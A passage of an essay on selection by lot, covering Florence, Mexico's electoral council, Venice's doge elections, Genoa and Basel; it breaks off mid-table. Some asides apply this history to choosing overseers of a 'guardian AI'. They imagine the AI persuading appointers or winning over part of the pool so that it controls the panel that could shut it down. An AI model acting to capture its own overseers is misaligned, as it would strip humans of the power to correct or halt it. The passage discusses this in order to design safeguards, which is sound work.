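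Under the Medici, an extra term between 1427 and 1456 was associated with a position 2.85 percentiles higher in 1457, and an extra term between 1457 and 1479 with a position 4.54 percentiles higher in 1480. These later figures can't be read as causal effects. The instrument no longer works for them, because the regime influenced whose names came up and may have favoured men who were getting richer anyway. The earlier period also includes seven years before Cosimo took control.

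Belloc and colleagues tried to address this by comparing men who had been equally wealthy in the previous survey, which they could do only for the smaller number who appeared in two surveys. The association did not shrink for 1457, but for 1480 it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 percentiles per term, so existing wealth seems to explain about a third of the 1480 association.

Loan records are a more direct sign that the regime rewarded its friends. The study found 159 voluntary loans to the city from lenders whose faction is known. Before 1434, the Medici's supporters and other lenders received about the same interest on average. In 1440–41, the only later years covered, the supporters received about five percentage points more. The sample includes only 28 lenders, but paying allies extra interest is a plausible way to turn political control into money.

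The total cost to the treasury is much harder to pin down. Belloc and colleagues multiply 150 terms a year by an average wealth of 4,785 florins and by the 17% more wealth that went with each extra term. They then assume that a third of the result came from public funds:

$$150 \times 4{,}785 \times 0.17 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 40{,}700 \text{ florins a year.}$$

They put this at 5.8% to 22.6% of Florence's annual forced loans, depending on the year. Their introduction gives a lower range, 2.75% to 10.6% of direct taxes, but only the higher one matches the yearly totals they list. The assumed third matters more than this discrepancy because nothing in the data determines it, so the true cost could be far from 40,700 florins in either direction. By comparison, they estimate that the extra interest in 1441 cost 1,261 florins, or about 0.7% of a year's forced loans.

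### Mexico's election councillors

Mexico has a recent version of the same problem. The National Electoral Institute (INE) runs the country's federal elections, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of congress, appoints the eleven members of the INE's council to nine-year terms. Every party has an interest in who they are, especially the governing party.

A technical committee examines the applicants and draws up a shortlist of five for each vacancy. In 2023 the Chamber's party leaders named three of the committee's seven members, the national human rights commission two and the national transparency institute two. The deputies can elect one person from each list by a two-thirds majority. If they miss the deadline or no candidate gets enough votes, the constitution requires them to draw a name from each list by lot, as the Cámara de Diputados' *Acuerdo de la Junta de Coordinación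 Política* (2026) sets out. If they don't hold the draw, the Supreme Court holds it in public.

In March 2023 four seats were vacant, including the council presidency, and the parties could not agree on whom to elect. The Chamber therefore used the lottery for the first time in the 27 years of the institute and its predecessor, Vocero reported. Deputies approved the procedure by 460 votes to 24 early on 31 March.

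The Cámara de Diputados' *Diario de los Debates* (2023), the official record of the session, gives the rules. The Chamber's secretaries, who came from several parties, drew lots to decide who would handle each list. They could not carry electronic devices or wear anything on their hands or arms that might hide what they were doing. All of them signed the five ballots for a list. One secretary folded each ballot in four, sealed it in a white envelope and put it in a transparent urn. Another turned the urn at least ten times and took out an envelope while looking towards the chamber. If she looked at the urn instead, she had to draw again, and a video recording would settle any doubt. The Chamber's president read out the winning name, then opened the other four envelopes and read out their names too, which proved that the urn had not contained five copies of the same name.

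Rigging such a draw would have been difficult, and the controversy was mostly about the names in the envelopes. Guadalupe Taddei, the council's new president, came from a family with ties to the governing movement in the state of Sonora. Maite Azuela, a member of the technical committee, had written a dissenting opinion describing Taddei as lacking autonomy, according to Radio Fórmula's *Diputados designan por insaculación a tres nuevos consejeros y presidenta del INE* (2023). The opposition National Action Party (PAN) had earlier accused Taddei of favouring Morena, the governing party, when she ran Sonora's electoral institute during the 2021 elections. She denied any partiality, Mexico News Daily reported.

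Jorge Álvarez Máynez led the deputies of Citizens' Movement, the only party that opposed the draw. He objected to the lottery itself, saying that choosing by lot meant giving up on politics because reaching agreement on these appointments was one of the Chamber's main responsibilities. Luis Espinosa Cházaro, speaking for an opposition coalition that included PAN, replied that the constitution provided for the draw and that the coalition would not discredit the people selected. Gerardo Fernández Noroña, on the government's side, said those people would have full legality and legitimacy. The bulletin by Cámara de Diputados (2023) summarises all three statements.

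Another defence, which Vocero quotes, was that nothing could be more transparent, because a commission had examined Taddei and a lottery had then selected her. The draw was transparent, since anyone could watch one name being drawn from five. But the public could learn very little from it about how the committee had chosen those five, and Azuela's complaint was about the committee's judgement.

The draw did impose some risk on the governing party. Palco Quintanarroense noted that it passed over Bertha Alcalde and other shortlisted candidates whom critics considered close to the government. The size of the risk depended on how many government sympathisers were on each list of five. If there were three on each, the government had a 13% chance of getting all four seats and a 97% chance of getting at least one. If there were five, it was certain of all four. Nobody has established the actual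 number, and the selection of one disputed candidate is weak evidence that the committee had stacked the lists.

When three more seats became vacant in 2026, the committee again prepared a list of five for each, which Cámara de Diputados' *Gaceta Parlamentaria* (2026) published on 20 April. This time there was no draw, and the deputies elected all three councillors the next day by 334 votes to 127. One of them, Arturo Chávez López, had advised President Claudia Sheinbaum in her earlier posts in Mexico City and had no experience of running elections, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico's Electoral Council Gets Three New Members* (2026). Opposition parties complained that the government had rushed the process. Sheinbaum defended the appointments and denied interfering, according to a press digest from IECM, Mexico City's electoral institute.

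In 2023 the governing coalition did not have two-thirds of the votes in the Chamber, so it needed either the opposition's agreement or a lottery. By 2026 it had enough votes to need neither. Mexico uses the lottery only to break a deadlock, so there is no draw when one side is strong enough to appoint whomever it likes from the lists. The same rule would work badly for choosing a guardian AI's overseers, because the lottery would not be used if the AI persuaded enough of the appointing body to agree on its preferred candidates.

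The presidency itself then became vacant. In October 2026 Taddei announced her resignation after allegations about contracts and conflicts of interest, which she called unproven, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico's Election Chief to Resign on 26 Oct* (2026). The allegations are weak evidence about the lottery, since an elected president could have faced them too. Blanca Cruz García, one of the councillors the deputies had elected in April, took over provisionally. According to El Imparcial's *La Suprema Corte deberá elegir a la nueva presidenta del INE* (2026), Taddei's permanent successor will serve until 2032, and the Supreme Court will draw a name from the five best-rated candidates if the deputies miss their deadline.

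Figueroa (2026) reported in *Elección de la nueva presidenta del INE podría irse a periodo extraordinario* that a PAN deputy warned in mid-November that disagreement over the procedure could delay the choice until early 2027. On 25 November both an election and a lottery were still possible. Arellano (2026) pointed out in *Atorón para relevo en el INE empuja una definición por mayoría* that Morena and its allies had 365 of the 500 deputies by then, enough to elect a president without a lottery.

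## Venice: the ten-round election of the doge

In Florence, whoever filled the bags of names could decide who governed. Venice chose its doge, the head of state for life, by a procedure that kept passing the decision to different people. A lottery reduced a group of electors to about ten men, who elected a larger group, which another lottery then reduced. In the tenth and last round, a college of forty-one men elected the doge. Venice adopted the procedure in 1268 and kept it, with minor changes, until the republic fell in 1797.

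### The ten rounds

The pool was the Great Council, an assembly of noblemen that had 480 members when Venice created it in 1172 and later grew to more than 2,000. Only members aged thirty or over could take part. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019) sets out the rounds as follows.

| Round | Method | Result | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot, from the Great Council | 30 men | – |
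| 2 | Lot | 9 men | – |
| 3 | Vote | 40 men | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 men | – |
| 5 | Vote | 25 men | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 men | – |
| 7 | Vote | 45 men | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 men | – |
| 9 | Vote | 41 men | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

A chronicle in Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* describes the draws of 1268. Officials made a ball of wax for each member of the council and hid a piece of parchment marked "Lector" in thirty of the balls. Each man took a ball, and officials broke the balls open in front of everyone. From round 4 onwards, a boy of eleven took a ball out of a hat for each man as officials named him.

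In the voting rounds, the men took turns nominating their successors. Walsh and Xia explain in *Venetian Elections and Lot-based Voting Rules* that in round 3 the first four of the nine named five people each and the other five named four each, forty in all. Men who had sat in the groups of nine, eleven or twelve could not join the final forty-one, so nobody could vote himself into it. In the last round, each of the forty-one nominated a candidate. They considered the names in random order, and the first man to get 25 approvals became doge.

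No family could have more than one member in the same group. Once a man's ball came up, officials removed his relatives from the rest of that draw. Da Mosto's *Doge* (1937), a guide to the Venetian state archive by its director, dates the rule for the forty-one to 1473, when Venice also barred relatives of the candidates.

The nobles had reason to fear that one family would take over. Seven of the 43 doges before 1268 came from the previous doge's family, including six sons who succeeded their fathers. By the time of the reform, the nobility had also split into two factions, the old houses (*Longhi*) and the new houses (*Curti*), which often fought over the dogeship. The *Longhi* often voted as a bloc in the Great Council.

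Earlier reforms had made the election indirect but still predictable. After the murder of a doge in 1172, Venice moved the choice from the popular assembly to eleven electors appointed by the Great Council. From 1178 the council named four men, who chose forty electors. A faction that controlled three of the four could choose all forty. A tied vote in 1229 led Venice to add a forty-first elector, and in 1268 it added the lotteries.

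Only two of the 75 doges elected under the new procedure came from their predecessor's family, and both were brothers of the previous doge. The procedure may not be the main reason, however. Mowbray and Gollmann, in *Electing the Doge of Venice* (2007), attribute the decline in family succession mainly to a mid-eleventh-century reform that stopped doges from appointing a co-regent, who had in effect been the heir. No doge between that reform and 1268 came from his predecessor's family either.

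Venice also isolated the electors. It shut them in a wing of the doge's palace, boarded up the windows and gave them beds and a kitchen. Campaigning was a crime against the state. The first nine rounds took three days on average, so a briber had little time to reach men whose names he had only just learned. The final vote could take much longer, and the 1618 election of Nicolò Donà lasted thirty days.

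### A briber's chances

Mowbray and Gollmann, two computer scientists, modelled the procedure with two factions, each supporting one candidate, and assumed that nobody changes sides. A faction with enough members in a group to meet the approval threshold fills the next group with its own people. Otherwise, the two factions divide the seats in proportion to their numbers. Mowbray and Gollmann left out the family rule and assumed that a bare majority of the forty-one could elect the doge, although the real threshold was 25.

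The nine men who vote in round 3 largely settle the result. A faction with seven of the nine can choose all forty members of the next group and then control every later round, provided it has at least 43 supporters in the whole electorate. A faction with two or fewer has lost, because the other side has at least seven. If a faction has three to six, later draws can still help either side. Mowbray and Gollmann calculate that a faction wins 19.55% of the time with three of the nine, 39.29% with four, 60.71% with five and 80.45% with six.

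If a briber controls a share *q* of a large electorate, the chance that his candidate wins is

$$P(q) = \sum_{i=0}^{9} a_i \binom{9}{i} q^{i}(1-q)^{9-i},$$

where $a_i$ is the chance of winning with *i* of the nine. For a briber with 30% of the electorate, the chance of getting exactly three of the nine is 26.7%. Multiplying this by 0.1955 gives 5.2 percentage points. The case of four supporters adds 6.7 points, five adds 4.5, six adds 1.7, and seven or more adds 0.4. His total chance is therefore about 18.5%.

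The table compares this with two simpler elections. In one, everybody votes and the majority wins. In the other, which Mowbray and Gollmann call probabilistic proportional representation, every voter puts a name into an urn and one ballot drawn at random decides the winner.

| Share the briber controls | Simple majority | Venetian procedure | Randomly drawn ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |
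| 20% | 0% | 7% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 19% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% | 60% |
| 70% | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| 80% | 100% | 93% | 80% |

In a simple majority vote, a briber who controls more than half of the electorate is certain to win. Under the Venetian procedure, a briber who controls 60% still loses a third of the time, and he would need about 77% to be 90% sure of winning. But the procedure also helps bribers who control a minority. One with 30% wins almost one time in five, though he would always lose a simple majority vote.

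The extra rounds partly explain this. Suppose Venice had stopped after the first draw and let the thirty men elect the doge by simple majority. A briber who controlled 30% of a large electorate would then have won only about 1% of the time, one with 40% about 14%, and one with 70% about 99%. Larger panels favour the larger side more, so a group of thirty favours it more than a group of nine does.

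Mowbray and Gollmann were interested in computer networks that have to elect one machine as leader. Many machines run similar software, so a single virus may infect more than half of them, and the attacker would be certain to win a majority vote. A guardian AI that won over most of a pool with one persuasive argument would pose a similar problem, and the Venetian rules would make its success less certain. The rules would be a poor choice if the AI had won over only a minority and a single captured panel could do irreversible harm. An AI that had won over 30% of the pool would win at least one of ten independent elections about 87% of the time.

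The two-faction model may also overstate how well the procedure resists bribery, because it assumes the briber's opponents act together. Mowbray and Gollmann consider an extreme case in which a bloc of 239 voters supports one candidate while each of the other 241 voters supports only himself. All 241 like the bloc's candidate least, yet he is more likely than not to become doge. The isolated voters sometimes have enough approvals between them to take control, but they can't use them because they don't agree on anyone.

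### Minorities and broad factions

Whenever neither faction could meet an approval threshold, the two had to negotiate, and either could hold up the election until it was satisfied. Mowbray and Gollmann find that, in an electorate of 480, the factions would more likely than not need to negotiate once the smaller one had 138 supporters, or about 29%. Two equal factions would need to negotiate about 82% of the time. A minority could therefore extract concessions even if it had little hope of electing its own candidate. No election stalled permanently.

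Molinari studies a simpler version, in which a randomly drawn college votes once, and separates the effect of the lottery from that of the high threshold. If neither faction reaches the threshold, each has a chance of winning equal to its share of the college. In a college of nine drawn from a large assembly with a 30% minority, the minority wins about 10% of the time if five votes are required, about 22% if seven are required, and 30% if all nine are required.

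Molinari proves that raising the threshold never lowers the minority's chance, and that this chance never exceeds the minority's share of the assembly. A smaller college helps small minorities but can hurt larger ones when the threshold is high. These results would not hold where a deadlock leaves things as they are, as in a vote on halting a guardian AI.

The lottery also makes it less rewarding to buy a few undecided voters. When two factions are evenly matched under simple majority rule, a few extra votes can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Under the Venetian rules, gaining another 1% of the electorate in such a contest raises a faction's chance of winning by only about 1.7 percentage points.

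Factions also had reason to keep recruiting after reaching a majority. Suppose 480 nobles vote and the winner divides 1,000 ducats among his supporters. Under simple majority rule, the best faction to join has 241 members, because any more would only reduce each man's share. Under the Venetian rules, a member of that faction could expect about 2.1 ducats, compared with about 2.4 in a faction of 357. The larger faction splits the money among more people, but it is much more likely to win. Mowbray and Gollmann find that 357, about three-quarters of the electorate, is the most profitable size.

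The nobles did not always divide into two camps, so Mowbray and Gollmann also simulated an electorate in which everyone ranked ten candidates at random. They ran the election 10,000 times for each of three sets of preferences, varying only the draws. With each set, one candidate won between 2,000 and 2,500 runs, although hundreds of men were eligible. The procedure seems to turn a slight lead in general popularity into a large advantage in the election, which would help a compromise candidate.

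The last threshold may have helped the result last. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, point out that it matches a modern formula for the majority a group should require. If voters' preferences are similar enough, this majority produces a single winner and rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The losing side could not then find another candidate who would have beaten the new doge by the same margin. Nobody in 1268 could have derived the formula, so the match may be a coincidence.

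### How hard is it to find a useful lie?

A voter who wants to manipulate an election has to work out which false vote would help. Walsh and Xia (2012), in *Lot-based Voting Rules*, ask whether a lottery makes this harder. In the elections they study, a random draw selects some of the votes, and an ordinary voting rule picks the winner using only those. For several well-known rules, they prove that finding a useful false vote is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of candidates grows.

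One of these rules is the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives more points to those ranked higher. A single manipulator who knows the other votes can quickly find his best vote when there is no lottery, but adding one means he has to consider how his vote would combine with an enormous number of possible samples.

This computational hardness would have given Venice little protection. The proofs require many candidates, but Venetian nobles usually backed only a few. Walsh and Xia show that the problem is no longer NP-hard when there are few candidates and manipulators, although their method would still be impractically slow with five candidates. They also warn that NP-hardness describes the worst cases, which may be rare. A manipulator could also settle for an estimate by simulating a few thousand draws, which a computer can do easily.

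More importantly, the Venetian electors voted after each draw, when they knew who else was voting. Walsh and Xia leave this case for future work in their 2012 paper, but expect it to increase the opportunities for manipulation. Their earlier paper on Venice describes an artificial voting rule under which a useful lie is hard to find before the draw but easy afterwards.

### Where influence got back in

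Mowbray and Gollmann think the easiest way to attack the procedure was through the person who drew the balls. At first this was a nobleman. In 1328 Venice gave the job to a boy, the *balotino*, presumably because a nobleman might cheat, though the chronicle of the 1268 election already describes a boy drawing the balls. On election day, the youngest member of the inner council of state prayed in St Mark's Basilica and then took the first boy he saw.

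Everyone knew when and where the boy would be picked, so a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him past the church at the right moment. Mowbray and Gollmann do not report that anyone tried this. They suggest that Venice could have prevented it by choosing the place at the last minute, with more than one nobleman involved, and by letting nobles object to a boy who seemed biased. History Walks Venice's *Balotin del Doge* says instead that the new doge chose the boy, who then became a ducal notary. If a boy could expect such a career from the winner, he had a reason to favour a candidate.

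Repeating the lottery in Venice gave a cheat more opportunities, because rigging any one of several draws could have decided the election. In round 8, a faction with only nine of the forty-five men could have won if the boy had included all nine among the eleven he drew, since nine approvals were enough to choose the forty-one. In Athens, by contrast, someone who rigged the first draw for jurors still faced the later ones. Modern draws can avoid relying on one person by using software whose result anyone can check.

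The lotteries could not stop manipulation among the final forty-one electors. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, an outsider, rose from 17 votes in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth, which made him doge. His critics alleged that some of his supporters had first voted for a candidate nobody wanted, which encouraged others to turn to Foscari, and had then suddenly switched their own votes to him. Such tactics worked best when the electors considered the candidates one at a time, and Venice later had them vote on all the candidates at once.

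Evidence of vote-buying is scarce. Molinari reports that some intrigue survived, but that serious scandals were rare and mostly occurred during the republic's decline. According to Da Mosto, the Great Council refused to confirm Giovanni Sagredo's election in 1676 because of fraud. As in Athens, the small number of known cases doesn't prove that cheating was rare.

From 1538, each of the forty-one electors needed the approval of a majority of the Great Council. This made it harder for a minority to pack the final college, but it also let a majority faction reject electors it disliked, which may have weakened the procedure. Mowbray and Gollmann's model leaves this rule out, so it may underestimate a majority faction's chances of winning in the later centuries.

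The procedure did not open the dogeship to newcomers. In 1297 Venice made it much harder for new families to join the Great Council. Mowbray and Gollmann find that 70 of the 75 doges elected under the 1268 rules came from families that already had a seat on the council in 1297, even though almost a quarter of those families had died out by 1400. More than a third of the doges came from thirteen families, all among the 24 that Venetians traditionally regarded as the city's founders. This fits Sintomer's finding that such lotteries mainly channelled competition within the elite.

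Venice also limited the doge's powers, which gave people less reason to corrupt his election. Da Mosto writes that a doge could not open official letters without his councillors, grant ambassadors private audiences, accept gifts or leave the city without permission. From 1501 inquisitors examined each doge's conduct after his death. A doge could still propose laws and preside over every council, so the office was worth having, but he did not control the state. Five centuries without a hereditary ruler are therefore weak evidence about how well the procedure would protect a more powerful post, such as a seat on a panel that could shut down a guardian AI.

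### Security or display

Arthur Wolfson, a historian whom Walsh and Xia quote, thought in 1899 that the Venetians made the election so complicated in order to eliminate all possibility of corruption. Mowbray and Gollmann suspect that much of the complexity was "security theatre", the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

Their best evidence is a shorter version of the election, with seven rounds instead of ten, that changes no faction's chance of winning by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nine men are drawn by lot directly from the council, and they elect 45, each of whom needs approval from seven of the nine. The draw of nine and the election of 45 are repeated twice, and the last 45 choose the doge.

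Some of the complexity had a practical use. Venice could have drawn the first nine men directly, but mixing 480 balls properly in an urn is much harder than mixing thirty. The intermediate votes always required three-quarters of the group, rounded up, and in groups of these sizes even four smaller factions together could not outvote the largest one.

Mowbray and Gollmann suggest that the long ritual was also useful because it let the nobles show one another that they took the choice seriously and would accept the result. It may also have reassured foreign merchants that Venice was stable. This is plausible, but complexity also makes cheating harder to detect. Bagg's argument that lotteries are hard to rig depends on rival factions being able to follow them. Although each Venetian draw was simple enough to watch, few people can have understood how the ten rounds worked together.

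### Genoa's rules of 1528

Genoa, another maritime republic, shows that a complicated mixture of lots and votes can also heavily favour one side. Its old nobles and its *popolari*, families that had come to power later, had fought each other for centuries. In 1528, after a revolt led by the admiral Andrea Doria, a new constitution declared them a single nobility. It sorted the families into 28 groups called *alberghi*, which were to have equal numbers of seats. A great council of 400, drawn by lot from 28 bags, elected the doge and the governors by simple majority. The candidates were chosen through a further series of draws, nominations and votes.

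Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated these rules using lists of the nobles from 1528. The former *popolari*, now called new nobles, made up 53% of the first list. If everyone voted with his faction, the new nobles had at least a 95% chance of a majority in the great council, and so of control over the highest offices. In a typical run of four councils, they would have filled all sixteen places among the governors and the procurators, who were former governors. Molinari cautiously estimates the chance of this at 83%.

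Most of this advantage came from the size of the council, since a draw of 400 from about 2,000 nobles usually preserves even a narrow majority. Drawing all 400 from a single bag would still have given the new nobles a 91% chance of a majority. The *alberghi* increased the advantage slightly, because five of them contained only new nobles and the largest ones, which held many of the old nobles, got no extra seats. Under the Venetian procedure, a faction with 53% of a large electorate would win only about 55% of the time.

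The old nobles kept some influence over decisions that required two-thirds of the council, because the new nobles had almost no chance of winning that many seats. But the council's main task was choosing officials, which needed only a simple majority.

The simulation can't show how Genoese nobles would have voted under long-term use of the written rules, because the nobles soon worked around them. Within a few years, an unwritten rule made the dogeship alternate between the factions and gave each faction one of the two governors elected every six months. The few breaches of this rule caused political turmoil. In 1547 Genoa reduced the role of the lot, which created new tensions, and in 1576 it abolished the system of 28 *alberghi*. The voting rules it adopted that year lasted until the republic fell in 1797.

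## Swiss cities: lotteries among pre-selected candidates, and their measured effects

Swiss republics of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries mostly elected a handful of candidates, then drew lots to decide which of them got the office. Venice instead drew lots to decide who would vote for its doge. According to Mellina and Dupuis (2019), in *Tirage au sort et démocratie*, Glarus began using lots in 1640 and Fribourg followed in 1650. Bern, Schaffhausen, Geneva, Schwyz and Zug adopted them between 1687 and 1694, and Basel began drawing lots among elected candidates in 1718.

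The cities introduced lotteries mainly to stop candidates from buying votes. Offices were profitable, a few families competed for them, and laws against bribery had failed. The draw gave candidates less reason to buy votes, because one who bought a majority could still lose.

### Glarus and Schwyz

The Alpine canton of Glarus elected its officials by show of hands at the Landsgemeinde, the yearly assembly of citizens. Candidates won votes with banquets, drink and cash. Aurèle Dupuis describes the canton's long struggle against this practice in a chapter of *Expériences du tirage au sort en Suisse et en Europe* (Chollet and Fontaine, 2017). Glarus banned it in 1540, but someone wrote beside the text of the law that it counted for less than nothing. The canton introduced fines in 1581. The rural cantons then gave up on prohibition and set an official price for each office, which the winner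 paid on taking up his post. A third went to the voters and the rest to the treasury.

The canton's richest citizen proposed the lottery. A chronicle of 1714 mentions a wealthy man who had become much poorer by buying votes, and explains the reform mainly as a way to limit such contests among the rich. From 1640 the Protestant assembly elected eight candidates for each post, four from the centre of the canton and two each from the north and south. A child then handed them eight balls wrapped in black, seven silver and one gold, and the man with the gold ball took office. The Catholic part of the canton adopted lots in 1649. The lottery did not apply to the highest office, Landammann.

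Cheating continued, and in 1764 the Protestant assembly forbade candidates to exchange balls, a swap that would have let a winner sell the office on the spot. Johann Zwicky held the post of deputy Landammann for thirty years by winning the draw five times in a row. The draw had three candidates at the time, so even if he was a candidate every time, his chance of winning all five in a fair draw was (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. A later historian of the canton wrote ironically of the lot's miraculous chance.

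Schwyz went further in 1692 and filled every cantonal office, including that of Landammann, by drawing lots among three elected candidates. Opponents soon restored ordinary elections. In 1718 the canton banned the lot permanently and set a bounty of 100 ducats on anyone who proposed it again.

In 1791 the Protestants of Glarus dropped the shortlist for several posts. They put the names of all citizens aged sixteen or over, roughly 5,000 men, into one rotating drum, probably a butter churn. Into another they put an equal number of slips, eight of which were winning ones. Officials drew a name and a slip together until all eight winning slips had come up, and a second draw picked one of the eight men. The first round of appointments took three days.

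A poor man could now win, but he still had to pay the fee. The governorship of Werdenberg, a territory that Glarus ruled, cost about 5,500 florins, or some 25,000 days' work at the average wage. Most of this went to the voters, at one florin each. When a farmer, Heinrich Ries, won the post, he sold it to an established magistrate. Other winners sold the chancellor's office for 4,000 florins and a mission to an Italian territory for 1,500. So the rich still got the offices, even if the draw was fair. A lottery for overseers of a guardian AI would have the same weakness if the people drawn could hand their seats to someone else.

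The same families governed Glarus throughout. To explain this, Dupuis points to the fees, life tenure in most posts, and a committee that could reject a man after he had won the draw. Earlier research cited in the chapter found that the lottery drew the leading families closer together, because they no longer had to outspend one another.

### How Basel raised the price of an election

In the city-state of Basel, councillors served for life and mostly chose their own colleagues. By 1666 one family, the Burckhardts, held three of the four most important offices. Geweke and Rost (2025), in *Lottery-Based Elections, Power Monopolization, and Urban Development*, trace the reforms that followed. In 1688 the city introduced secret voting and began excluding a random third of the voters before each election. This often just made corruption more expensive, because candidates bribed more people.

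A group of clergymen petitioned for a stronger lottery in 1714. The great council, the larger of the city's assemblies, adopted one with three steps in 1718, after irregularities in the election of two officials.

1. Voters drew white and black balls. Between half and two-thirds of them drew black and could not vote.
2. The others drew numbers that split them into three groups, and each group elected one candidate.
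3. Officials put the three names into capsules in one bag. A second bag held three more capsules, two with blank papers and one with the name of the office. The mayor and the head of the guilds, each wearing a glove, took a capsule from each bag at the same moment. A candidate won when his name came out together with the office.

In 1740 the city doubled the number of groups and candidates to six.

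A simple calculation shows how much harder this made bribery. The small council, which ran the city from day to day, had 64 members. Suppose one has died, the other 63 can vote on his successor, and two factions compete. Suppose also that exactly two-thirds of the voters drop out under the rules of 1718, leaving three groups of seven.

| Rule | Votes a faction needs to be certain of winning | Chance of winning with 25 of the 63 |
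|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, before 1688 | 32 | 0% |
| One-third excluded, from 1688 | 43 | under 1% |
| Two-thirds excluded, then a draw among three, from 1718 | 60 | 27% |

Under the last rule, four voters outside the faction might all be placed in the same group and name their own candidate, so the faction needs 60 of the 63 voters to rule this out. The drawback, as in Venice, is that a minority faction sometimes wins.

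A candidate could no longer buy a certain seat, because even a guaranteed place on the list gave him only a one-in-three chance. A council scribe in Zurich claimed in 1713 that a seat there cost between 1,000 and 1,500 pounds in bribes. If a certain seat was worth 1,200 pounds to a candidate, a one-in-three chance was worth 400. But each election now had three places on the list for sale, so the candidates could still spend 1,200 pounds between them. Total bribery would fall only if the candidates disliked the risk or could no longer tell whom to pay.

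Peter Ochs, a Basel politician of the 1790s, called the lottery "a dam against obvious bribery". Mellina and Dupuis think corruption persisted in the Swiss republics until the French invaded in 1798. Both could be right if bribery became less obvious without disappearing.

### Basel compared with Zurich

Zurich is a useful comparison because it discussed a lottery after an uprising in 1713 but never adopted one. Both cities were Protestant textile centres with 10,000 to 15,000 inhabitants and guild-based councils, and people in both complained of bribery and family rule. Geweke and Rost collected records of 1,202 politicians who sat on the two cities' leading councils between 1666 and 1794.

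They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each family's percentage share of the seats. They counted people with the same surname as one family. Basel's secret council, the inner government, had 13 members. If each came from a different family, the index would be about 770. If one family held four seats and nine others held one each, it would be about 1,480.

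The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in Basel with the change in Zurich over the same years:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{Basel after} - \text{Basel before}) - (\text{Zurich after} - \text{Zurich before}).$$

As an invented example, if Basel's index fell from 1,500 to 1,200 while Zurich's rose from 1,400 to 1,600, the estimated effect would be −300 − 200 = −500. Subtracting Zurich's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both cities equally, such as a general drift towards oligarchy. The result is the lottery's effect only if both indices would have changed by the same amount without it. Geweke and Rost also adjusted for wars, internal conflicts, famines, epidemics and natural disasters.

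Before 1718, seats on Basel's secret council were at least as concentrated as Zurich's, but afterwards they were consistently less so. The small council changed more slowly, as expected with members serving for life, but from 1728 its seats were also less concentrated than Zurich's.

The lottery mostly benefited merchants, who gained seats on Basel's secret council at the expense of rentiers, a group that included people living off investments and property as well as officers, lawyers and doctors. This was partly because fewer people prepared for a career in government once a draw could end it. Colonel Isaak Burckhardt complained of "all those miserable merchants who are our Kings". Craftsmen had no better chance of high office than before, so power spread only within the elite.

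Basel's economy also did better than Zurich's. Before 1718, revenue per person from the tax on foreign trade and the estimated volume of trade had followed similar paths in the two cities. Both measures then grew faster in Basel. Basel's spending on roads, buildings and other infrastructure pulled ahead only after 1740, and Geweke and Rost trust this result less because the two cities had already been diverging. They also repeated the analysis as if the reforms had happened 20 or 30 years earlier. The apparent effects shrank, vanished or turned negative, which suggests that the lottery did not simply follow a boom already under way.

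The finding about seats is more convincing than the one about prosperity. A lottery acts directly on who gets a seat, but it can affect trade only through later decisions, and most of the growth in trade came after 1740. With only two cities to compare, anything else that happened to Basel alone after 1718 would look like an effect of the lottery. Basel also did not adopt the lottery at random. Its clergy supported reform while Zurich's backed the government, and a revolt in 1691 had given Basel's great council the power to make laws.

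Basel's lottery may not explain the whole gap. In 1713 Zurich barred members of its small council from actively running a trading business, which probably kept merchants out. Admissions to citizenship could also matter, since Zurich admitted only two new citizens in the whole eighteenth century, while Basel admitted 1,643 people between 1696 and 1798. Still, drawing lots for its government for eighty years does not seem to have ruined Basel.

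### Professors by lot, and Leonhard Euler

The law of 1718 also covered the University of Basel, where powerful families had interfered in appointments. *How to prevent leadership hubris* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Candidates submitted proof of their qualifications, and the university's governing body decided who was eligible. If two or three were eligible, a draw chose between them. If there were more, a lottery divided the professors into three electoral colleges. Each college proposed one candidate by secret vote, and a draw picked one of the three.

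The physics chair fell vacant in 1727. Leonhard Euler, who was nineteen and would become one of the greatest mathematicians in history, wrote a treatise on sound to support his application. The chair went to Benedict Staehelin, and Euler left in April for the academy in St Petersburg and never returned.

The professors most probably rejected Euler before the draw, and they would have rejected him without a lottery. Popular accounts say instead that he was unlucky in the draw, which would make him a perfect example of a lottery's drawbacks. In *Leonhard Euler, seine Heimatstadt und ihre Universität*, Gehr and Mattmüller (2010) call his application hopeless because he was so young and had published so little, while many of his rivals were older and some were already well known. He got one vote, from his teacher Johann Bernoulli, who had welcomed the city's new lottery in a letter of 1718. The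 university had about eighteen professors, or roughly six to a college, so one vote would hardly have put Euler on the list of three. Gehr and Mattmüller do not mention a draw.

The university declined in the eighteenth century. When the great council asked why in 1724, the professors blamed low salaries and a lack of support from the city. The University of Basel's *Endless discussions about reform* recounts decades of these debates, covering housing, the cost of private lessons and the need for a riding school, but it lists no complaint about the lottery. The lack of complaints is only weak evidence that the draw did little harm, because the professors had got their own chairs under the system and most universities were struggling at the time.

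### Choosing leaders in a laboratory

Berger and colleagues tested Basel's method on 864 students in Zurich, divided into groups of six. Everyone answered 30 general-knowledge questions under time pressure. In 48 groups the best scorer became leader, in 48 a lottery picked the leader from all six members, and in 48 a lottery picked the leader from the three best scorers.

The leader then divided money among all six group members. An equal split gave everyone 210 units. The most selfish option gave the leader 370 and the others 10 each, which cut the group's total from 1,260 units to 420. The experimenters measured overconfidence by comparing how many answers people thought they had got right with how many they had.

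| Method | Leader's lead over the others, in correct answers | Overconfident leaders | Leaders who chose a selfish split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scorer | almost 7 | 28 of 48 | 15 of 48 |
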